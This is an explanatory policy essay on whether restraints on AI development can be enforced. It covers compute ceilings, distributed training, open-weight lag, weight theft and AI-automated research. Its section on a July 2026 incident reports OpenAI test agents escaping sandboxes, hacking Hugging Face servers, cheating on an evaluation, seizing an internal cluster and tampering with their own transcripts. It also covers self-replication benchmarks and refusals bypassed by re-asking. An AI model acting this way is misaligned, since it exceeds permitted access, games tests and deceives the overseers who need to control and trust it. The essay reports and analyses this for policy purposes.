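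The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each of several capability levels, the author drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. The 60× figure is an average of the lines, weighted by the author's own judgement, and it depends a good deal on those weights. The author forecast a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

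These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Post-training has improved quickly since 2023, and Ho and colleagues left it out. Catching up is also easier than reaching a new level of capability, because a developer who is behind can train on the output of a stronger model, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it was distilled from and took 3% of the compute. Developers can save compute this way only after someone has built the stronger model. The catch-up rates therefore seem right for estimating how soon others could match today's best models, but are probably too high for capabilities that no model has yet.

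Thin data explains much of the rest. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so a trend line may be fitted to only a handful of models, and Epoch AI mentions slopes as absurd as 30,000 times a year. Developers also tune new models to do well on popular tests. A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought its estimate was too high for reasons like this, but found its figures of 16 to 26 times a year at three capability levels reasonable, or maybe slightly high, for a measure based on benchmark scores.

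The lower estimates have problems too. Ho and colleagues assumed that every developer's methods were equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that this could bias their result substantially, and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls the objection potentially devastating. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares their figure with two similar ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4 times a year in 2025, and a study of falling prices for open models estimated about 3. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because a guess, a price trend and a word-prediction test do not measure the same quantity. Ho's best guess for all training is now about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

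### How long a ceiling lasts

Suppose a capability takes C FLOP to train today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it takes C/gᵗ. It slips under a ceiling T when C/gᵗ = T, which gives

t = ln(C/T) / ln(g)

Here C is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. The table shows how many years pass before reaching the same capability takes no more than 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's ceiling), about 2 × 10²³ FLOP (a year's work for 16 H100s), and about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (a year's work for one).

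| Yearly gain | Under 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s for a year | One H100 for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 years | 7.1 years | 9.6 years |
| 6 times | 3.5 years | 4.4 years | 5.9 years |
| 10 times | 2.7 years | 3.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 16 times | 2.2 years | 2.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 60 times | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 2.6 years |

The figures in the table are for chips running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. Under the more optimistic assumptions behind MIRI's draft, 16 H100s would do about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. The figures in the second column would then fall by 0.8 years at the slowest rate and 0.2 years at the fastest.

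The yearly gain matters more than anything else in the formula. Lowering the ceiling tenfold adds 2.1 years if the gain is 3 times a year, but only about 7 months if it is 60 times. Setting a stricter ceiling once is therefore not enough. To keep the same protection at 3 times a year, the authority would have to lower its ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in about four years. By then the prohibition would cover runs that the draft leaves unrestricted.

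Other proposals have higher ceilings. *How to Catch a GPU* lists one that sets the ceiling at 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute needed to match the 2025 frontier would fall below that in 3.6 years if it shrank by a factor of 3 each year, or in 2.2 years if it shrank by a factor of 6. Two other proposals would forbid only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. They would have allowed every 2025 model and are meant to stop considerably more capable ones.

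All these dates are for models as capable as the largest of 2025, which may not be dangerous enough to justify a ceiling. If the capability that worries governments takes ten times as much compute, it arrives 2.1 years or 7 months later, as in the example above. Nobody knows the right value of C. The formula also assumes that the yearly gain stays constant, but limits on research could lower it and AI systems that do research could raise it. It further assumes that better methods help runs of every size equally, which may well be wrong.

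### Whether small runs gain as much as large ones

Ho and colleagues estimated that about a decade of improvements together cut compute needs by a factor of 22,000, but they never observed a reduction that large in their data. They cautioned that their work gives no compelling evidence that anyone can train extremely small models to match much larger ones.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing savings by experiment. They removed improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements each saved less than a factor of two. Together, those they tested saved less than a factor of ten, and adding estimates from the literature for the others kept the total below a factor of 100.

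Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. When they extended this trend to the scale of 2023 runs, they could account for a 3,360-fold saving in compute. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that saving came from the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Developers adopted the better balance around 2022, and it also saves more compute in large runs.

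If future improvements are like these two, a fixed ceiling would erode more slowly than the table suggests, because a run held at 10²⁴ FLOP would gain less from each new method than frontier runs that keep growing. Some measured algorithmic progress might even stop. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of ever larger modern models appears to make algorithmic progress of 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but none when compared with ordinary Transformers, over which it has a constant twofold advantage. The apparent progress over LSTMs comes from growing compute, and a ceiling would end that growth.

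But the runs in these experiments were far smaller than any a government would want to forbid. The models had at most 29 million weights, and the trends come from runs of around 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP. Sixteen H100s running for a year do at least 200,000 times as much computation. That total also exceeds the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP that Gundlach and colleagues take as the scale of 2023, where the large savings had already appeared. So their result does not show that a 16-chip cluster would fail to get those savings, and the extrapolation from tiny models to the scale of 2023 is very long.

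In a more relevant comparison, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b (2025) does much better than GPT-3 (2020) on a broad test of knowledge, with about the same training compute. GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, close to what 16 H100s can do in a year. Epoch AI estimates that this is a gain in training efficiency of 2 to 5 times a year. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and OpenAI may have trained the newer one partly on the output of stronger models, but it is at the right scale and needs no extrapolation. If that range continued to hold, the capability of the largest 2025 models would come within reach of 16 H100s in about 5 to 11 years.

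Better data may explain why modest training runs have improved so much. Epoch AI notes that companies now filter their data heavily, generate much of it artificially and spend billions of dollars on it, and that capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data. If data is the main driver, erosion may not be as slow as their results suggest, because a small developer can use a good dataset too.

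It is also unclear whether a ceiling would slow the invention of new methods. Gundlach and colleagues think it might, partly because researchers without large computers could overlook improvements that show little benefit in small runs but help in large ones. Barnett (2025) is more doubtful in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Half of them could still have been developed if nobody had been allowed more than 8 H100s.

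These findings are compatible because Barnett counted improvements, while Gundlach's group measured how much compute they saved. Half of the improvements could account for much less than half of the savings. In that case, a compute ceiling would slow progress without stopping it.

### Capability that a training ceiling does not count

A developer can also get more out of a model by letting it work longer on each problem, which is called inference scaling. This became practical in 2024 with "reasoning" models, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, these models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but made each use of the model substantially more expensive.

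The ceiling counts the compute developers use to teach models to reason through reinforcement learning, but not the compute a finished model uses to answer. If reasoning brought a tenfold gain on top of the progress in the table, the compute needed to match the 2025 frontier would fall below MIRI's ceiling 2.1 years sooner, assuming that compute needs fall threefold each year. The higher estimates already include reasoning models, so subtracting this time from their results would count the gain twice.

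Training compute can be a misleading guide to a model's capability. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A training compute limit set between the two models' totals would have prohibited GPT-4.5 while allowing GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is more capable.

Barnett concludes in *The Closing Window* that governments may have to monitor inference if longer running times can make a model dangerous. Monitoring would be easier if dangerous amounts of inference took many chips, because these would mostly be in large data centres that inspectors already visit. A ceiling on training compute would serve little purpose if a model could become dangerous after running for an hour on a few chips.

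A completely new AI design could have a more sudden effect. The formula assumes smooth progress, but Gundlach and colleagues think progress has come mainly from rare design changes, with long periods of small refinements between them. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer cut compute needs by a factor of about 7 (interval 3 to 46), equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A new design that cut compute needs by a factor of 100 would reduce the first figure in the table by 4.2 years, to 1.5.

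Barnett calls this possibility speculative, but rates both new paradigms and ordinary algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. After a sudden jump, the authority would have to lower its ceiling quickly.

### Training one model at several sites

The 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft rules out large unregistered runs only as long as each cluster works alone.

In ordinary large-scale training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the same model and train it on different parts of the data. After every step, the groups exchange their results and update all the copies together. Otherwise the copies would diverge, and the developer would end up with many poorly trained models instead of one good one. These constant exchanges move an enormous amount of data, so developers have built very large sites with very fast connections.

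DiLoCo, a method from researchers at Google DeepMind, makes the exchanges less frequent. Each group trains by itself for a set number of steps before the groups combine the changes in their copies of the model. Combining every 24 steps instead of every step cuts the data sent to roughly a twenty-fourth. A later version sends the model a piece at a time, which also avoids sudden peaks in traffic.

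In both versions, all the groups still have to keep pace with one another, so one broken chip can hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends the combined result back while the groups keep working.

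The team compared this method with standard training on a model with 5 billion weights and 1 trillion tokens of data. With training split across eight groups of chips, the model averaged 69.8 on a set of language tests and 58.8 on tests with images, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for standard training. The split training needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. In a simulation of the breakdowns expected among 1.2 million chips, the hardware did useful work 88% of the time with eight groups, compared with 58% with the standard method. The method also worked in experiments that used two generations of chips in the same run, and with groups that joined only when spare capacity was available.

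The team wanted to make training more reliable for a company with its own data centres. It used only about a thousand real chips, and the largest model it tested had 9 billion weights. By the usual approximation, the 5-billion-weight run took 6 × (5 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 3 × 10²² FLOP, which is about 1/17,000 of the compute used in the largest runs of 2025 and 1/30 of MIRI's ceiling.

Nobody has publicly shown that the method works at the frontier, but the results give little reason to expect it to fail. Douillard and colleagues report that it improves predictably as models grow and compares better with standard training at larger scales. Charles and colleagues had found similarly predictable improvement in 2025, when they worked out scaling laws for the original DiLoCo. Barnett adds that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing research of this kind.

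For now, the number of chips needed offers some protection. Matching a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year would take 2,500 clusters of 16 H100s, even if they cooperated perfectly, and many people would have to know about the project. But algorithmic progress reduces this number quickly. After three years, it would fall to about 93 clusters if the compute needed shrank by a factor of 3 each year, or about 12 if it shrank by a factor of 6.

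### Memory caps and smaller clusters

Barnett suggests that governments could limit the memory in each unregistered cluster. This might work because in DiLoCo each group holds a complete copy of the model. A site with too little memory for a large model cannot help train one this way, however many other sites there are.

Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of fast memory. The weights of the largest open models fill about 1 terabyte, and training takes considerably more memory than storing the weights. The draft's limit of 16 chips therefore already works as a loose memory cap for H100s, though newer chips have more memory each. A cap written in terabytes would be simple to apply, since manufacturers publish the memory capacity of every chip.

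People also need this memory to run large models. Under a tight cap, a hospital or university that wanted to keep its data on its own machines would have to choose a smaller model, register its cluster, or rent capacity in a monitored data centre. Governments would also need to tighten the cap over time, because small models keep getting better.

If a memory cap were not enough, governments could require owners to register smaller clusters. Eight H100s fit in one standard server, so lowering the registration threshold from 16 to 8 would bring in many laboratories and small companies that own only one or two machines. Below that, inspectors would have to deal with individual workstations. The number of owners would rise steeply with each reduction, while each could do a smaller amount of dangerous training.

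Barnett also mentions asking internet providers or intelligence agencies to look for traffic that suggests distributed training. He doubts that providers would catch a competent adversary. They would also have to examine the traffic of huge numbers of customers who have nothing to do with AI, which seems very intrusive for a check that would mostly catch careless people. A memory cap intrudes much less, so it looks like the better measure to try first. Barnett rates advances in distributed training as difficult to reverse, so it would help to have a cap ready before the methods reach frontier scale.

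### The breaking point

Clusters below a certain size are too small for governments to find. *How to Catch a GPU* uses the term "enforcement breaking point" for the size at which a policy stops working. The paper's finding is narrower than the claim that every regime has such a point and fails as a whole below it.

It divides enforcement into three jobs: stopping the misuse of registered chips, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. As the permitted run gets smaller, the first two become more expensive but have no obvious size at which they fail, while the search for hidden chips does. If nobody is concealing sites, authorities can find most of those down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but their chances drop sharply below that. If a state is concealing them, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The lower figure is based on a single analysis of public information,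 and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Ten thousand H100s could pass MIRI's ceiling within days, so searching for sites could never enforce that ceiling by itself. In 100 days, the same chips could do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By the formula, the 2025 frontier would come within their reach after 2.4 years if compute needs fall threefold a year, or after 1.5 years if they fall sixfold. From then on, a site that authorities might well miss could reproduce the most capable models of 2025 in 100 days.

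The site's operator would still have to own 10,000 unrecorded chips. A government has little control over how fast methods improve, but once it tracks all new chips, it only needs to search for those that disappeared before tracking began.

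## Models that cannot be recalled once they exist

If the ceiling comes too late or a hidden site evades it, and someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, governments have to stop people from running it. Far more computers can run a large model than can train one.

Holding a trained model in memory takes far fewer chips than training one at the largest scale. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights in files totalling 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20 of them can just hold the model. The world's 20 million H100-equivalents could support about 140 simultaneous training runs on the scale of the largest in 2025, but they could form about a million clusters of 20.

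Barnett describes two ways to monitor inference. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as designing a biological weapon, or check that chips run only approved models. Looking for forbidden work would require some view of what customers are doing. Checking for approved models would reveal less about customers but would block harmless models that nobody had yet approved. Either method would have to cover clusters too small to matter for a training ceiling.

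How much control governments have left depends on who holds the weights, and on whether the model needs anybody's help to keep running.

### While only the developer has the model

Even if a company fully obeys a government's order to delete a dangerous model, proving the deletion to a rival government is hard. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

Ordinary training leaves copies of a model on each group of chips, and developers regularly save versions, called checkpoints, in case something breaks. If training left 1,000 copies and inspectors had a 99.9% chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance that none survived would be only 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Eliminating a model is harder to verify than eliminating warheads, which inspectors can count and watch being dismantled, because a copy of a model is as good as the original and fits on a portable drive.

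Tamper-proof records of every copy would help only against copying that the records capture. An attacker with access to a chip can sometimes work out what data it holds from physical signals such as its power use. Barnett points out that the developer would find this easier than any outsider, since it owns the hardware.

OpenAI had trouble tracking copies of its own models in July 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had stopped all work with the family of research models mainly responsible and locked down their weights. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which it had missed because it was rarely used. OpenAI had full access to its own systems and strong reason to find every copy. Foreign inspectors would have less access, and might be dealing with a company that wanted to keep a copy.

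Barnett thinks the creation of a dangerous model should at least trigger monitoring of the developer's inference and of any attempt to move the weights out. Even that may come too late if somebody has already taken them. He rates this stage as almost impossible to reverse. That seems right for agreements between rivals, but it is probably too pessimistic for a government dealing with a company it trusts, because the company could keep a model locked away for years without having to prove it to anyone.

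There would also be pressure to use the model. A system this capable would be valuable, and people would disagree about how dangerous it was, especially if its main strength was AI research.

### How soon an open model follows

Once a developer has published weights, removing the original file achieves very little. Keeping one company's model secret may only delay the spread of its capabilities, because other developers usually publish a model about as capable within months.

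Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Two government bodies have made similar comparisons. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The October figure in the table comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

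| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |

AISI used 70 separate tasks and several simulated networks. On one network, an attacker has to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It made little effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated their lag.

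It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, longer than its 2026 figure, but Epoch AI's general measure rose from about three months in October 2025 to four. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares them with private tests and finds that they understate it by almost a factor of two. On that basis, Epoch AI's four months would be nearer eight. However, private testers often run open models through outside hosts, which may serve them badly and exaggerate the gap.

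These lags start when a closed model reaches customers, so governments have somewhat longer than the lag itself. Suppose a company finishes a dangerous model in January and starts selling access in March. With a lag of four to seven months, a similar open model would appear between July and October, six to nine months after the first was finished. By then officials would have to recognise the danger and either persuade every capable developer not to publish or have a working way to monitor inference. Clymer estimates that engineers would want about a year just to slow the connections between servers securely, so the tools would probably come too late unless they were ready before the dangerous model was.

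Stopping a model's publication takes far fewer resources than monitoring inference, but several governments would have to act. Chinese companies make GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek, so American law could not stop their release.

Publishing a model's weights also removes most ways of controlling misuse. A company that runs its own model can watch for dangerous requests, ban users, repair a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model. With open weights, the main protection left is training the model to refuse harmful requests, and users can often undo that training. AISI had little need to undo it when testing DeepSeek V4-Pro, because the model refused hacking tasks only occasionally and the testers got past those refusals by asking again.

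### Theft and distillation

A thief can eliminate the lag. The theft might also stay secret, and other governments would then not know they had a second developer to restrain.

In the best-known leak, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading beyond a small group, but they could hardly confirm afterwards that nobody had made another copy.

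Laboratories seem much better protected against ordinary criminals than against states. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, listed 38 ways of attacking weights and concluded that defending them against the most capable attackers would take significantly more investment. The security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 expressly excluded attacks by states that specifically targeted the company.

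Limiting outgoing traffic is one of the more practical defences against weight theft because the weights are so large. At a gigabit a second, 1.56 terabytes would leave a building in three and a half hours. At the 100 kilobytes a second that Clymer suggested for each rack of chips, it would take 180 days. Barnett cites a 2026 paper by Brown and colleagues, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, on how thieves can shorten this time by compressing the files. Tenfold compression would still leave 18 days, which gives defenders a fair chance to notice. But a traffic limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

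Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, so a developer can copy a model's abilities without access to its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A company can look for such accounts and hide its model's intermediate reasoning, but it can't hide the answers that customers pay for. The new model is often smaller than the original, so it may also run on fewer chips.

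Outsiders cannot distil a model that the developer uses only internally. Keeping the most dangerous models off the market should therefore lengthen the lag as well as preventing misuse by customers. The developer would lose revenue and could still use the model internally.

### Models that keep themselves running

If a model could copy itself to new computers, pay for them and evade attempts to shut it down, governments would have no operator to give orders to. Researchers call this ability autonomous replication and adaptation. Barnett worries about models that combine it with catastrophic capabilities, because a model that can replicate could otherwise be fairly harmless.

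*RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Stickland and colleagues at AISI, divides self-replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on new machines, and staying on those machines. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models could rent cloud servers and steal weights from a simple security setup, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would run reliably. Later in 2025, AISI reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60%, but it still thought a real-world attempt was unlikely to succeed.

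These results are for models well behind those of late 2026, so they probably understate what current ones can do. But passing a test of each part separately is easier than completing the whole process while somebody tries to stop it. A large model would also need a steady income, unless it could steal the money or the computers. At $2.50 an hour per H100, renting the 20 needed to hold Kimi K3 would cost $36,000 a month.

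Once a dangerous model was replicating freely, there would be few ways to stop it. Barnett cites a 2025 RAND report by Vermeer that considers disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet, but he thinks even these might fail.

### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best real-world evidence of what AI agents can do once they escape a test environment. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, with many of their usual safeguards turned off. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access.

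The agents could still use a server that supplied approved software. They turned it into a message board, and from 8 July they exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained administrator access to some of the company's systems and downloaded private code. Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack.

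The agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed that the marking software would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face even though this did not improve their scores.

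OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, after an alert, the staff on duty advised that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI then stopped the evaluations, cut the test machines off from the network, deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and began rebuilding the affected systems.

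This worked because the models were still running on computers that OpenAI controlled. According to OpenAI, the agents in the attack took credentials, code and data, which is different from setting up copies of themselves elsewhere. But they showed some of the skills that replication would require. On 19 July, agents from another research model found a signing key left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. Agents also took control of an OpenAI cluster and reached credentials for its cloud services. The cluster supported the virtual machines used in tests, so this does not show that they could have stolen weights, but it suggests that laboratories now have to protect weights from their own models as well as from spies.

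Outsiders have checked part of OpenAI's account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for six days on behalf of the testing organisation METR, and describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the early warnings and the later break-in at OpenAI's own cluster, so readers mostly have to rely on the company for those events.

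OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon. If they lag by the usual amount, they would do so between about November 2026 and February 2027. OpenAI could end its own incident by shutting down the model, but nobody could shut down every copy of an open model.

### How much a released model could do

Someone who has a model's weights still needs many chips to use them on a large scale. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and someone with 20 chips has about 1/85,000 of that. Large projects, such as running thousands of AI researchers at once, would need a big data centre, which inspectors can find. Governments could therefore keep some control over a leaked model by controlling large clusters.

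This is much less reassuring about harms that need little inference. One simulated network attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. A terrorist who wanted advice on making a weapon might need even less inference.

The hardware barrier is also lower than the size of Kimi K3 suggests. Twelve H200s have about 1.7 terabytes of memory, which is enough to hold the model, and MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep that many without registering them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page in a Dell catalogue lists a standard server as suitable. The hardware needed to match a given level of performance also shrinks quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance frontier models had reached a year or less earlier.

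People who favour open weights have good reasons that have little to do with whether release can be undone. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to anyone, and researchers can study its internal workings, as one of AISI's teams does. The supplier also cannot withdraw an open model, whereas customers of Anthropic's closed models were cut off by the June 2026 export-control order. If only closed models were legal, a handful of companies and their governments would decide who could use advanced AI, which worries many of the people who distrust emergency powers.

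Open models are useful to defenders too. A company can use one to search its own software for weaknesses cheaply and without showing the code to an outsider. Because open models lag behind the best closed ones, those with access to the closed models have some time to do this first, which OpenAI calls a "defenders window", but they have to act quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

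As of late 2026, no public test seems to have shown that a released model is catastrophically dangerous in Barnett's sense. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at its release in June, yet it performed about as well as GPT-5.2, a closed model from the previous December. Newer open models are stronger, and the evidence of harm is becoming more worrying. Lambert (2026) writes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October marked when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But disclosures are partly a sign that defenders are finding vulnerabilities, and they fall well short of a catastrophe caused by open weights.

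The lack of a demonstration is only moderately reassuring, because there is no agreed test for the whole definition. The definition includes models that someone could modify into dangerous ones, and people keep finding ways to improve models after release. A developer can test a model thoroughly before publishing it and still misjudge what others will turn it into a year later.

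## AI systems that do AI research

A model can be catastrophically dangerous in Barnett's sense merely because it is good at AI research. Such a model would threaten the option to restrain AI because lasting restraint has to limit research as well as training, and the proposed methods for limiting research assume that humans do it.

### Limits on research while people do it

Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research for restraint to last more than a few months. If methods improve threefold a year, a training run at the legal ceiling would match a first-day run 1.7 times as large after six months, and one 243 times as large after five years.

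MIRI's draft treaty would sort restricted research into two classes. Researchers could continue "controlled" work under supervision, but nobody could do, fund, teach or publish "banned" work. A new international office would draw the boundaries and answer researchers' questions about them.

The plan depends on how many people officials would have to watch. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in six developers' publications about their models. They raised the estimate to about 5,000 because companies such as Anthropic and xAI publish too little to count. The critical group is probably much smaller. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge compute budget. But around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge.

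Interviewing 5,000 people twice a year would take about 50 interviewers, each doing four interviews a week. Covering all 70,000 conference attendees would take about 700. The staffing is therefore feasible, provided that important ideas do not come from the millions of people outside both groups.

Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could sit in to prevent misconduct. They would also track where researchers worked and place auditors in organisations whose work was hard to tell from banned research. Inspectors could also look for indirect evidence, such as an unapproved method in a permitted training run, which would probably mean that someone had done banned research.

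The draft would void confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations. It would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues also mention paying researchers who lose their work. The International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, did this for former Soviet weapons scientists to keep them in peaceful jobs.

Barnett points out that researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. A state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its classified research, and then it cannot show its rivals that it has no secret programme, even if it has none. But it would struggle to recruit many leading researchers without anyone noticing their disappearance.

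### Scientific freedom and the line around forbidden work

Scientists usually cannot foresee what a discovery will be good for, which is one reason to let them choose their own problems. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, argued in his 1962 essay *The Republic of Science* that scientists coordinate best by responding to each other's results, and that a central authority would make them less effective. A ban on better training methods would also be a serious loss to people with no interest in superintelligence, because those methods make ordinary AI cheaper to develop.

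American law has a shaky precedent for keeping privately created information secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this "born secret" rule violates the First Amendment. A similar rule for AI would raise the same First Amendment question in a field with far more civilian uses.

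Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But they could name the experiments they were worried about, whereas almost any improvement in machine learning might help make general-purpose models more capable.

Suppose a hospital team finds a way to train a model that reads X-rays with half the data. If the method also works for language models, the team has made a restricted discovery by accident. The draft would give the team a secure channel for reporting such discoveries, but researchers who expect officials to keep a result secret have good reason not to report it. Limits on training across many sites seem a better place to start because they are easier to define and would affect fewer people.

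Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin with funding and publication, since most researchers want to stay employed and within the law. This would be much less intrusive than tracking individuals, but it would do little about methods that companies develop and already keep secret.

### When the researchers are copies of a program

Interviews and whistleblowers help expose secret projects because a large project needs many people, any of whom might talk. If AI systems did most of the work, a secret project might need only a few loyal managers. Nobody could track the AI systems through jobs or travel, as is possible with human researchers, because the systems would be copies of a program running on whatever chips the managers had.

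*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI systems matched expert researchers at about today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Its 22 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. For a company with OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the estimate works out very roughly to one researcher per chip. At that ratio, a hidden site with 10,000 chips could run more AI researchers than the 5,000 people officials had planned to interview, although some of the chips would have to run experiments instead.

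The work could also break the ban on research while staying within the other rules in MIRI's draft, including its compute limits. The draft permits inference on existing models. If one of those models could do research, its owner could have it read published papers, propose a better training method and write the code. The model could then test the method in training runs below 10²² FLOP, which the draft leaves unrestricted, or improve the software that lets models work as agents, which needs no training. To detect this, inspectors would have to monitor what people were using inference for.

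Automated research is easier to supervise in one respect, because a company can record every instruction and line of code that passes through its systems. Inspectors could search those records for forbidden work, but only if they knew the site existed and could trust the records. Chan and colleagues note that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

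### How much research AI systems already do

Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Chan and colleagues, who give the starting point as 1% in March, describe this as work Claude completes autonomously with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so the trend is probably more informative than the exact percentage.

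The share of the work Claude does is also different from how much it speeds up research. If the index measured researchers' time, and Claude did its 26% instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would go ten times as fast, so most of the acceleration would come when people had little left to do.

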